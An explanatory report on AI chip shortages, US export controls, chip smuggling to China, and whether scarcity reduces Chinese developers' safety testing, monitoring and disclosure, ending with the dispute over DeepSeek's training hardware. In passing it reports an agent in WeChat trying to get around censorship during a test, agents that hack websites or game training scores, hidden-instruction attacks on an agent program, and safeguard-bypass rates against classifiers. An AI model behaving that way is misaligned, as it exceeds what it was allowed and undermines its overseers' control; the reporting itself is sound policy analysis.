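# Scarce and smuggled AI chips: effects on developers' safety practices and on government oversight of computing power

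## Why chip supply could affect AI safety

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run AI models. The leading supplier is the American firm Nvidia, and people in the field measure computing power, or compute, in units of its H100 chip. Demand has exceeded supply for years. Since October 2022 the United States has also barred the best chips from China, but a grey market has grown up to bring them in. One worry is that shortages and smuggling make AI less safe, because a developer that is short of chips, or that has chips US law denies it, may test and restrict its models less. Chips may also help governments oversee AI, since a building full of hardware is easier to find and control than software.

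### What developers use the chips for

During training, chips pass vast amounts of text through a model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together. Running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, also takes chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but that popular products run so many copies that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute when the paper was written.

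AI developers can spend far more on compute for experiments and other development work than for the final training runs behind their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these costs at three developers. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, final runs made up about 10% of the roughly $5 billion spent on R&D compute in 2024. At two far smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they made up 23% and 12%. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. The sample is small, but the pattern held across budgets that differed more than twentyfold.

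The same H100 can do any of these jobs, so they compete for chips. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and in spring 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had too little, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora to free chips for coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that H100 rents rose 40%. By late November, the head of the chipmaker AMD still described demand as ahead of supply, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, but the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, pointed to falling rents and to Anthropic handing chips back.

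How directly one use of chips reduces the supply for another is disputed. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the Sastry paper, argued on ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that more compute for research means less for deployment. A reader objected that the big laboratories fix each research team's compute budget in advance and keep those chips constantly busy, so a surge in customer demand does not simply reduce what researchers get. If the reader is right, safety researchers compete for chips more with other researchers at their laboratory than with customers.

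"Safety" here means evaluations, monitoring and release controls. Safety evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, mostly before release. For example, biologists might ask a new model for help growing a pathogen, phrasing the request in hundreds of ways. Monitoring happens while the model is in service. A second, smaller model might read conversations and flag attempts to write malware. Release controls limit who can use a model and how. A developer might give a model that is very good at finding software flaws only to security firms it has vetted.

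### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the connection between chips, including Nvidia's A100 and the forthcoming H100. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017 and Nvidia to need years to design a replacement. They did not realise that Nvidia could disable parts of a finished chip by blowing tiny fuses on it, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia made the A800, which it could lawfully sell to China, by cutting the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and leaving its processing power unchanged. The H800, a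 version of the H100, needed only minor redesign. The government did not act until October 2023, although former officials told CSIS that it had understood the problem by December 2022.

The 2023 rule restricted chips based on their total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which ruled out the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the later H200 but enough memory bandwidth to suit inference. A Chinese developer could therefore face a severe shortage of chips for training but a much milder one for serving users. In 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

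In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to close the route through third countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule exempted the United States and 18 partners from licences, capped total computing power for most other countries, and set a presumption of denial for licence applications involving China, Russia and North Korea (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*). The rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026, in a new rule that also extended controls to rented compute (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

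US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and approved them in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip at the time, again for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January 2026. It moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the maker shipped to American customers, and the buyer had to screen remote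 users. An independent US laboratory also had to test samples of the chips for performance, but it did not check the models that would run on them.

Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but China then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting its permission, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Some of China's chip shortage therefore results from its own government's decision to restrict imports.

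### Four kinds of supply

The term "chip shortage" covers situations that differ considerably in law. Chips are lawful but scarce when a developer is allowed to buy them but cannot get enough. Anthropic was in that position in spring 2026, and so is a Chinese company that has a licence for H200s but never receives them.

Diverted chips are chips that have been moved, usually through a third country, to a place or user that US export law forbids. Reselling them inside China may be legal there. GZERO Media notes that local vendors are not barred from selling them, and that public records show Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips as late as November 2026.

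Offshore access means renting chips in a data centre abroad. BIS had long advised that export rules did not cover sales of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a departure from that advice. Before the rule, Chinese developers could often legally rent chips that they were barred from importing.

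Domestic chips come from Chinese designers, mainly Huawei with its Ascend series. In May 2025, BIS concluded that Huawei had developed the Ascend in violation of US controls and warned that using the chips would also violate them.

The best public attempt to estimate the size of each source is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which expresses every chip as the number of H100s with the same peak performance.

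| Source of China's compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimates that China's total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI alone had 10% to 15% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. The two figures use different bases, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI seems to have had about as much compute as all of China.

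An H100-equivalent is also more useful in some rows of the table than in others. Nvidia will not service a cluster of diverted chips, and domestic chips may perform worse than promised. ChinaTalk doubted that developers could use rented chips abroad for large training runs because of long-distance communication delays. A reader replied that Chinese limits on sending user data overseas were probably the bigger obstacle.

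### How supply could affect safety

The simplest argument is that chips used for experiments or for serving customers are not available for safety work. This argument is weaker for testing finished models, which only requires running them. If a few dozen chips can run a copy of a model, a developer with enough chips to train it almost always has enough to test it. A developer that doesn't test is more likely to lack staff, time or will than chips. The argument is stronger for monitoring, which needs more computing power with every conversation, and for safety research that involves training many models to see what goes wrong in them.

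Time may matter more than chips, because serious testing can delay a release for weeks, and a developer that already trains later and more slowly than its rivals has a motive to cut that testing short. Followers can also learn from the leaders what works. Denain and Wu therefore expected them to spend less on exploration, and found that this was true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai. Anthropic, a competitor, has accused MiniMax of taking more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for its own training. A developer that catches up by imitation could acquire a dangerous ability without having done the experiments that would have shown it how the ability arises. But developers that aren't short of chips also have reasons to rush. Axios describes well-funded American laboratories that fear losing customers to one another as soon as they fall behind.

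Concealment is a problem mainly with diverted chips. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. If it had trained on H100s, CSIS notes, admitting it would amount to confessing to a breach of US law. A developer in that position has reason to publish less about its training and to keep auditors out of its data centres. Outsiders then have one less way to check on the developer, even if it skips no tests. However, testing a model requires access to the model, not to the machines behind it, so a developer could hide its hardware and still publish complete safety results.

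A shortage of chips for inference may also push a developer towards open weights, which means publishing the trained model for anyone to download. Serving a popular model takes thousands of chips. A developer without them can publish the weights, let other people supply the machines, and still gain users and a reputation. This weakens safety considerably, because the developer cannot monitor or recall copies on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy can train the safeguards out of it. But developers also publish weights for other reasons. Meta did so for years despite being one of the companies best supplied with chips in the world.

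Scarcity could also make AI safer. Models have become more capable largely because developers trained them with more compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. A developer with fewer chips should take longer to reach any given dangerous ability, giving everyone else more time to prepare.

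Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says US policy aims to slow Chinese AI and gain time. It predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to do so, because of smuggling and because better algorithms get more out of each chip. CSIS argues that better algorithms also help developers with plenty of chips, who use the compute they save to build stronger models. Both can be right, because a developer can reach a given capability without catching up with the leader. CSIS cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute could match a given model roughly two years later. Its distance from the leader might never shrink, but it would still gain the dangerous capability, and the two-year delay would help only if somebody used it for safety work. Export controls do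 not require that, and their stated aims are to preserve an American lead and to deny China's military the technology.

### Why regulators look to compute

Sastry and colleagues originated the now usual form of the argument that compute is the part of AI that governments can best control. They credit T. Hwang with being among the first to see compute's importance. Their argument rests on a contrast with data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

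Chips are physical objects, and regulators can detect them in large numbers because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts and need a large building with heavy cooling. Sellers and data centres can deny users access to chips, and only one user can occupy a chip at a time. Chips are also countable, and engineers can measure their performance. A handful of companies control the key steps of production, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms. The paper argues that governments could therefore do three things: see who is building what, steer compute towards uses they favour, and enforce rules by withholding it. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, and they disagreed about which measures would be wise.

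They also acknowledged the weak points. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and learning that requires someone to report on customers' work, which reduces privacy. Developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. Some specialised models could be dangerous even with little compute. Controls also create a reason to smuggle, and chips that a regulator could easily count at the factory are hard to count after they pass through several resellers. ChinaTalk's highest estimate of the number of diverted chips is about seven times its lowest.

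## What Chinese developers say about chip shortages and safety work

Estimates of China's chip supply don't show how its developers divide their chips between safety work and everything else. The most direct evidence comes from people inside the companies, who talked about the shortage during 2026 to foreign visitors, at a conference in Shanghai and on a stage in Beijing. They would like Washington to lift the constraint they were describing, so it matters who was talking to whom. Their statements can be partly checked with arithmetic, because the compute a safety test needs is fairly easy to estimate.

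### What the staff said

In May 2026 a group of American and British writers and AI experts spent nine days visiting Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. According to China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the company had so little compute. One worried more about AI's effect on jobs than about existential risks.

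This could mean that Moonshot can't spare the chips for such research, or that its staff see nothing to study yet because they don't expect a company with so few chips to build a superintelligence. The phrase "little need" fits the second reading better, though it is the newsletter's paraphrase. If that reading is right, more chips would give the technicians a reason to start the research. But a developer can misjudge how far it is from a dangerous ability, and about two months after the visit Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model strong enough to stir debate in the United States.

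The hosts wanted to make a good impression. The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper that covered the trip, quoted an unnamed source who called it a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas, and China Chatbot advises readers to read the observations with that in mind. But telling Western AI experts that safety research is overrated is unlikely to impress them, so the remark is fairly good evidence of what the technicians think. It is weaker evidence that chips are the reason, because Moonshot is hiring people to procure cloud capacity and data centres and would gain from looser controls. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, by another member of the group, concludes that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. This supports Moonshot's account of the shortage but not of its effect on safety.

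*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, an American institution, describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. At the time, observers were expecting a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September. Several people at Chinese laboratories argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more compute, because laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They said US restrictions leave fewer resources for testing and evaluation.

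The speakers directly claimed that scarcity reduces safety testing, but this is also a lobbying argument. They were anonymous and were talking to visitors who would carry the message to American readers. The most frequent request to Washington from Chinese contacts at the same conference was to take Chinese firms off sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own listings. The account gives no example of a laboratory skipping a test because it lacked chips. Graylin and colleagues also found that developers already regard their own government's safety rules as a burden, which makes it doubtful that they would use extra chips for more testing.

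In January 2026, Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who led Alibaba's Qwen models at the time, spoke at a Beijing summit organised by Z.ai (Zhipu) and Tsinghua University. He said OpenAI puts a massive amount of compute into next-generation research, whereas at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years, according to Bloomberg reporting in Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026).

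Lin was speaking mostly to the Chinese industry and had reason not to admit weakness in front of rivals, so his statement is more credible than an anonymous appeal to Americans. However, Alibaba did want more chips, and sought roughly 950,000 under the US licensing scheme that began a month before he spoke. Lin was also talking about research in general. If serving customers leaves less computing power for all research, it presumably leaves less for safety research too, but he did not say so.

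### What safety work costs in compute

Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, is a convenient test case because the company published the figures needed for the calculation. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which is a word or part of a word. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore:

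6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

Running the finished model takes only the two operations for prediction. Suppose that Moonshot set the model 1,000 evaluation tasks and ran each one ten times, with a million tokens per run. That would be generous for a written question and reasonable for a long task such as trying to break into a test network. The runs would use 10 billion tokens in all:

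2 × 32 billion × 10 billion ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about 0.02% of the training run.

The estimate is crude and too low. It omits some of the computation a model does to refer back to earlier text, which grows large in long tasks. A chip generating text is also idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Suppose that training ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed and the evaluations at only 5%. Training would take about 2.1 million chip-hours and the evaluations about 3,600, or 0.17% as much. A developer with 64 H100s would finish the evaluations in under two and a half days. At $3 per chip-hour, they would cost about $11,000. Business Today reported that Z.ai and MiniMax raised more than $1 billion between them when they listed their shares in January 2026.

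A serious programme could be much larger if the developer tested many versions of the model during training or used harder tasks that take the model longer. But a programme a hundred times the size would still use only about 2% as many operations as the training run. If final training runs take as small a share of R&D compute at Moonshot as Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax, this larger programme would use less than 1% of Moonshot's R&D compute.

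The conference claim is therefore hard to accept if it means that developers lack the chips to test finished models. Calculated the same way, other kinds of safety work require much more computing power. The monitoring rows in the table assume that Kimi K2 processes a trillion tokens a day for a year.

| Work | Operations | Share of Kimi K2's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Training Kimi K2 once | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
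| 1,000 evaluation tasks, ten runs each | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| The same tasks on 20 versions of the model | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| Further training of one copy on 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0006% |
| Training 20 models a tenth of the size on a tenth of the data | 6.0 × 10²³ | 20% |
| Monitoring for a year at 1% overhead | 2.3 × 10²³ | 8% |
| Monitoring for a year at 23.7% overhead | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 186% |

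Both overhead figures come from Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers against written rules on topics such as chemical weapons. In Anthropic's automated tests, the first version, published in early 2025, cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model. A later version, from January 2026, reduced the added compute to about 1%. It checks the main model's internal activity during every exchange, which takes very little compute, and runs a larger classifier only when something looks suspicious.

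If a company like Lin's uses 60% of its chips to serve customers, the early classifiers would have needed another 14% of all its chips, while the later ones would need 0.6%. Alibaba could hardly have spared 14% if it was as stretched as Lin described. Scarcity was therefore a good reason for developers to skimp on this kind of monitoring in 2025. It is a much weaker reason now, provided that they can build the more efficient version, which takes engineers who understand the model's internals. The computing power another developer would need also depends on its model and on how many topics it wants to screen. Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on a narrow set of weapons-related subjects.

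Alignment research, which studies how to make models behave as their developers intend, varies widely in how much compute it needs. Training a finished model a little further to see whether it starts to deceive people takes very little. Studying how a harmful tendency arises during training may require training many models from scratch. Twenty small models could take a fifth as much compute as Kimi K2 did, and repeating Kimi K2's full training run with one change would take as much as the original run. A developer short of chips therefore has a reason to leave such experiments to others.

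The Moonshot technicians' remark is reasonable if they had these experiments in mind. But a lot of work on the dangers of very advanced AI uses small models or none at all, and a few researchers could do it with a single rack of chips. A shortage can explain why Moonshot would do less of this research than OpenAI, but not why it would do almost none.

### Other reasons for doing little safety work

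China Chatbot describes an attitude of dealing with problems later at every laboratory the group visited, including those with significant compute. This counts against the chip explanation, because laboratories with more chips should take a noticeably different view if shortages were the main obstacle to safety work. The evidence is one visitor's impression after meeting a few people at each company, but it is the closest thing in the testimony to a controlled comparison.

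The staff the group met did show some concern for safety in a more everyday sense. Technicians had been working for months on agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. One developer said the hardest part was stopping the company's agent from hacking websites. That team had written its own safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Several researchers said they concentrate on practical problems with current models, whereas many of their counterparts in Silicon Valley seem as preoccupied as their bosses with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most work. For one Moonshot technician, AGI just meant AI that matched him at his own work. People who think of advanced AI in that way have less reason to study how it might escape human control, however many chips they have.

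Chinese developers need permits from the Cyberspace Administration of China to offer their models in China, and Graylin and colleagues report that officials mainly understand "safety" as security and control of information. Laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter. A company with a spare week before a release has good reason to spend it on the tests its regulator requires, which mostly cover forbidden content. Officials pay less attention to biological or chemical weapons. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, one state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

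The Chinese government tests AI models for more than political content, and it widened its attention further during 2026, neither of which required more chips. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* relates that CAICT, a government research institute that evaluates AI models, reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned in February 2026 of security risks in OpenClaw, a popular agent program, and that the national cybersecurity emergency team warned in March that attackers could give it hidden instructions. By September, the newsletter reported, the AI regulator was flagging loss of control and biological risks.

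Regulation and the chip shortage may not be entirely separate causes. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy alternates between control and growth depending on how the country judges its technological and economic position. If officials relax controls when they think China is behind, a chip shortage could weaken safety rules even if it didn't affect any laboratory's testing budget. China Chatbot reports a late-night conversation during the May trip in which someone said the Cyberspace Administration was staying fairly hands-off so that the industry could develop. This remark is weak evidence, and the speaker may have meant only the rules on content.

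Commercial pressure is easier to document. According to China Chatbot, companies are rushing agents to market, and this haste almost certainly explains why the version of OpenClaw that Tencent built into WeChat began trying to get past China's internet censorship to find information during a test. The Shanghai conference exhibited more than 100 models in 2025 but far fewer a year later, because weaker developers had dropped out or merged. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the survivors increasingly depend on foreign users, whom American companies also want. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that the rivalry could have downsides. Companies in this market would have reasons to hurry even if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

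Skilled people may be scarcer than chips for safety work. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, compared advertisements from six Chinese developers with those of leading American laboratories. The Chinese jobs required an average of 1.6 years' experience and the American ones 5.5. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted advertisements that gave no figure as zero. Among Chinese advertisements that gave one, the average was 3.4 years. The study didn't count safety jobs, so it can't show whether Chinese companies hire fewer people for them. But a less experienced workforce probably has fewer people who have run a difficult evaluation. Good engineers are also expensive. According to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is offering special stock options to keep its AI team, and a Chinese robotics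 start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist.

The shortage of people also suggests a more believable version of the conference claim, which is that chip scarcity could reduce safety work by taking up engineers' time, even though the tests themselves need hardly any compute. Graylin and colleagues point out that Chinese laboratories lose some engineering time to the chip shortage because they have to adapt their models to domestic chips. Practitioners told them that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the international leaders. Wu and colleagues found that ByteDance has advertised for people who can optimise models for Huawei's Ascend chips and those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Engineers doing this work have less time to build safety tools such as monitoring systems. Confirming that scarcity reduces safety work would require knowing how laboratories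 assign their staff, and whether engineers freed from adapting models would move to safety or to the next product.

### Licensed chips and safety work in 2026

If a lack of chips holds back safety work, a large new supply should increase it. The United States appeared to provide a test of this in December 2025, when it began approving sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X to Chinese companies. Suppliers had asked to sell 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 879,868 of them between December and May, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records with a press release of 19 November, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, emphasised buyers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. His emphasis is political,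 but the totals come from the government's own licensing data.

Companies received approval for very different shares of the chips they requested. Tencent received permission for all 150,000, while Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of roughly 950,000, or about 8%, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Baidu could buy 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Mathur lists about 75,000 Nvidia chips and a similar number from AMD for ByteDance, and nearly 100,000 from the two suppliers for the ride-hailing company Didi. Some approvals therefore went to companies that are not among China's leading AI model developers.

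By May none of the approved buyers had received an H200, according to Reuters reporting in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). On 14 July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" relative to the number licensed, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. Kessler was defending the policy against critics, so he had a reason to stress how few chips had been shipped, but his account fits the earlier reporting. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that ByteDance and Tencent then received the first deliveries, but that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

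Sales rose in the autumn before they stopped. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, but that figure covered its whole Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200, and the company did not say how many it had sold. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number that BIS had approved. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands. At the same assumed price, the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion. That is far more than Nvidia's reported sales, so the company had presumably not yet recorded most of them as sold.

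An H200 has the same peak performance as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so the autumn sales would have added about 3% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for China. Full delivery of the approved chips would have added about 30%, enough to change how laboratories divided their compute. The actual increase was probably too small and too recent to change that.

Chinese safety work grew in 2026, but much of the growth began before licensed H200 chips arrived. AI Safety in China noted that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments by early 2025. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that its first-quarter monitoring of frontier models showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. No licensed H200 had reached China by then. At the July conference, Graylin and colleagues described a growing network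 of Chinese organisations that evaluate models. Its most technically capable member may be the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. There is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that a bad result would stop the release.

Several announcements followed the first deliveries and could be read as effects of the new chips. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reported that the company had put the department on the same level as Seed, its AI research division. The timing is consistent with such an effect, since ByteDance was among the first to receive licensed chips, but the department's name alone is weak evidence that the company is doing more of the evaluations and monitoring discussed here. The department grew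 out of a data team from 2023, and most of the work that TechNode lists is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. Its head previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

Other developers took more specific measures. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, DeepSeek worked on stopping agents from gaming the scores used to train them, and Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's briefs from September and October. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot is among the licensed buyers that Mathur and Business Today name. They may have gained compute in other ways, since Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. But Chinese officials were also paying more attention to dangerous AI in those months, and President Xi had spoken about safety at the July conference. Staging a release and restricting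 a model's use for cyberattacks take very little compute, so both companies could have taken these steps without more chips.

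## DeepSeek: disputed hardware, disclosure and safety tests

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its main models, so outsiders can test their safety without relying on what its staff say. US officials have accused it of training on smuggled chips. Its main releases are V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025, V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September 2026. The company named the chips it used to train V3 but not those it used to train V4, so comparing the two models can help show whether its safety work changed over the same period.

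### The chips behind V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia could lawfully sell that chip to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's technical report put the total at about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months for a cluster of that size. Outsiders could check whether this was plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took:

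6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's figures imply that each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second over the 2.8 million chip-hours, a third of an H800's peak speed at the usual 16-bit precision. Large training runs commonly reach a similar rate, so the figures are consistent with each other.

DeepSeek could have owned many more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3's final run. In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China alleged that the company was using tens of thousands of restricted chips, though some of them may have been lawful when DeepSeek bought them. Tom's Hardware reported that investigators have also looked into whether DeepSeek obtained restricted Nvidia hardware through intermediaries in Singapore.

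DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 to reason at length before answering. When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that it had used 512 H800s for this training and acknowledged that it owned A100s, which it had used for preparatory experiments. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought thousands of A100s before the United States banned their sale to China. DeepSeek was therefore willing to name its hardware when it had a lawful explanation for having it.

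### The dispute over V4

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for server companies to inspect them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the question, said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme.

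A senior Trump administration official made a similar allegation to Reuters on 23 February 2026, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had acquired the chips, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

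V4 came out two months later in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had avoided Nvidia by training V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, which is more than Huawei had claimed. Huawei's statement is compatible with the US allegation, since DeepSeek could have used both kinds of chip. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company tested a method for speeding up the model on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware.

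In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, finds it notable that DeepSeek named V3's training chips but not V4's. The omission fits the official's prediction, but it is weak evidence of smuggling because DeepSeek also had a domestic reason to keep quiet. Beijing had reportedly told the company to adapt V4 to Huawei's chips, so admitting that it still depended on Nvidia would have been embarrassing.

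The amount of training doesn't settle the matter either, because DeepSeek could have trained models of this size without any Blackwells. It trained V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, on 33 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion, on 32 trillion. Together the two runs took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times as many as V3. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, the same 2,048 H800s could have done this in about seven months, and sixteen months passed between the releases of V3 and V4. The estimate leaves out trial runs, later stages of training and the chips DeepSeek needed to serve its users, so the company probably had considerably more hardware.

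Better evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips came in November 2026, when researchers matched patterns in V4's published weights to those chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that the method cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export law. If DeepSeek rented them abroad, its use of them might have been legal.

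DeepSeek has been more open about its shortage of chips for serving users. When it released V4, it said the model's capacity would remain limited until the second half of 2026, when Huawei's Ascend 950PR systems were due to ship at scale (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). McGuire concluded that DeepSeek could not offer V4-Pro to most customers.

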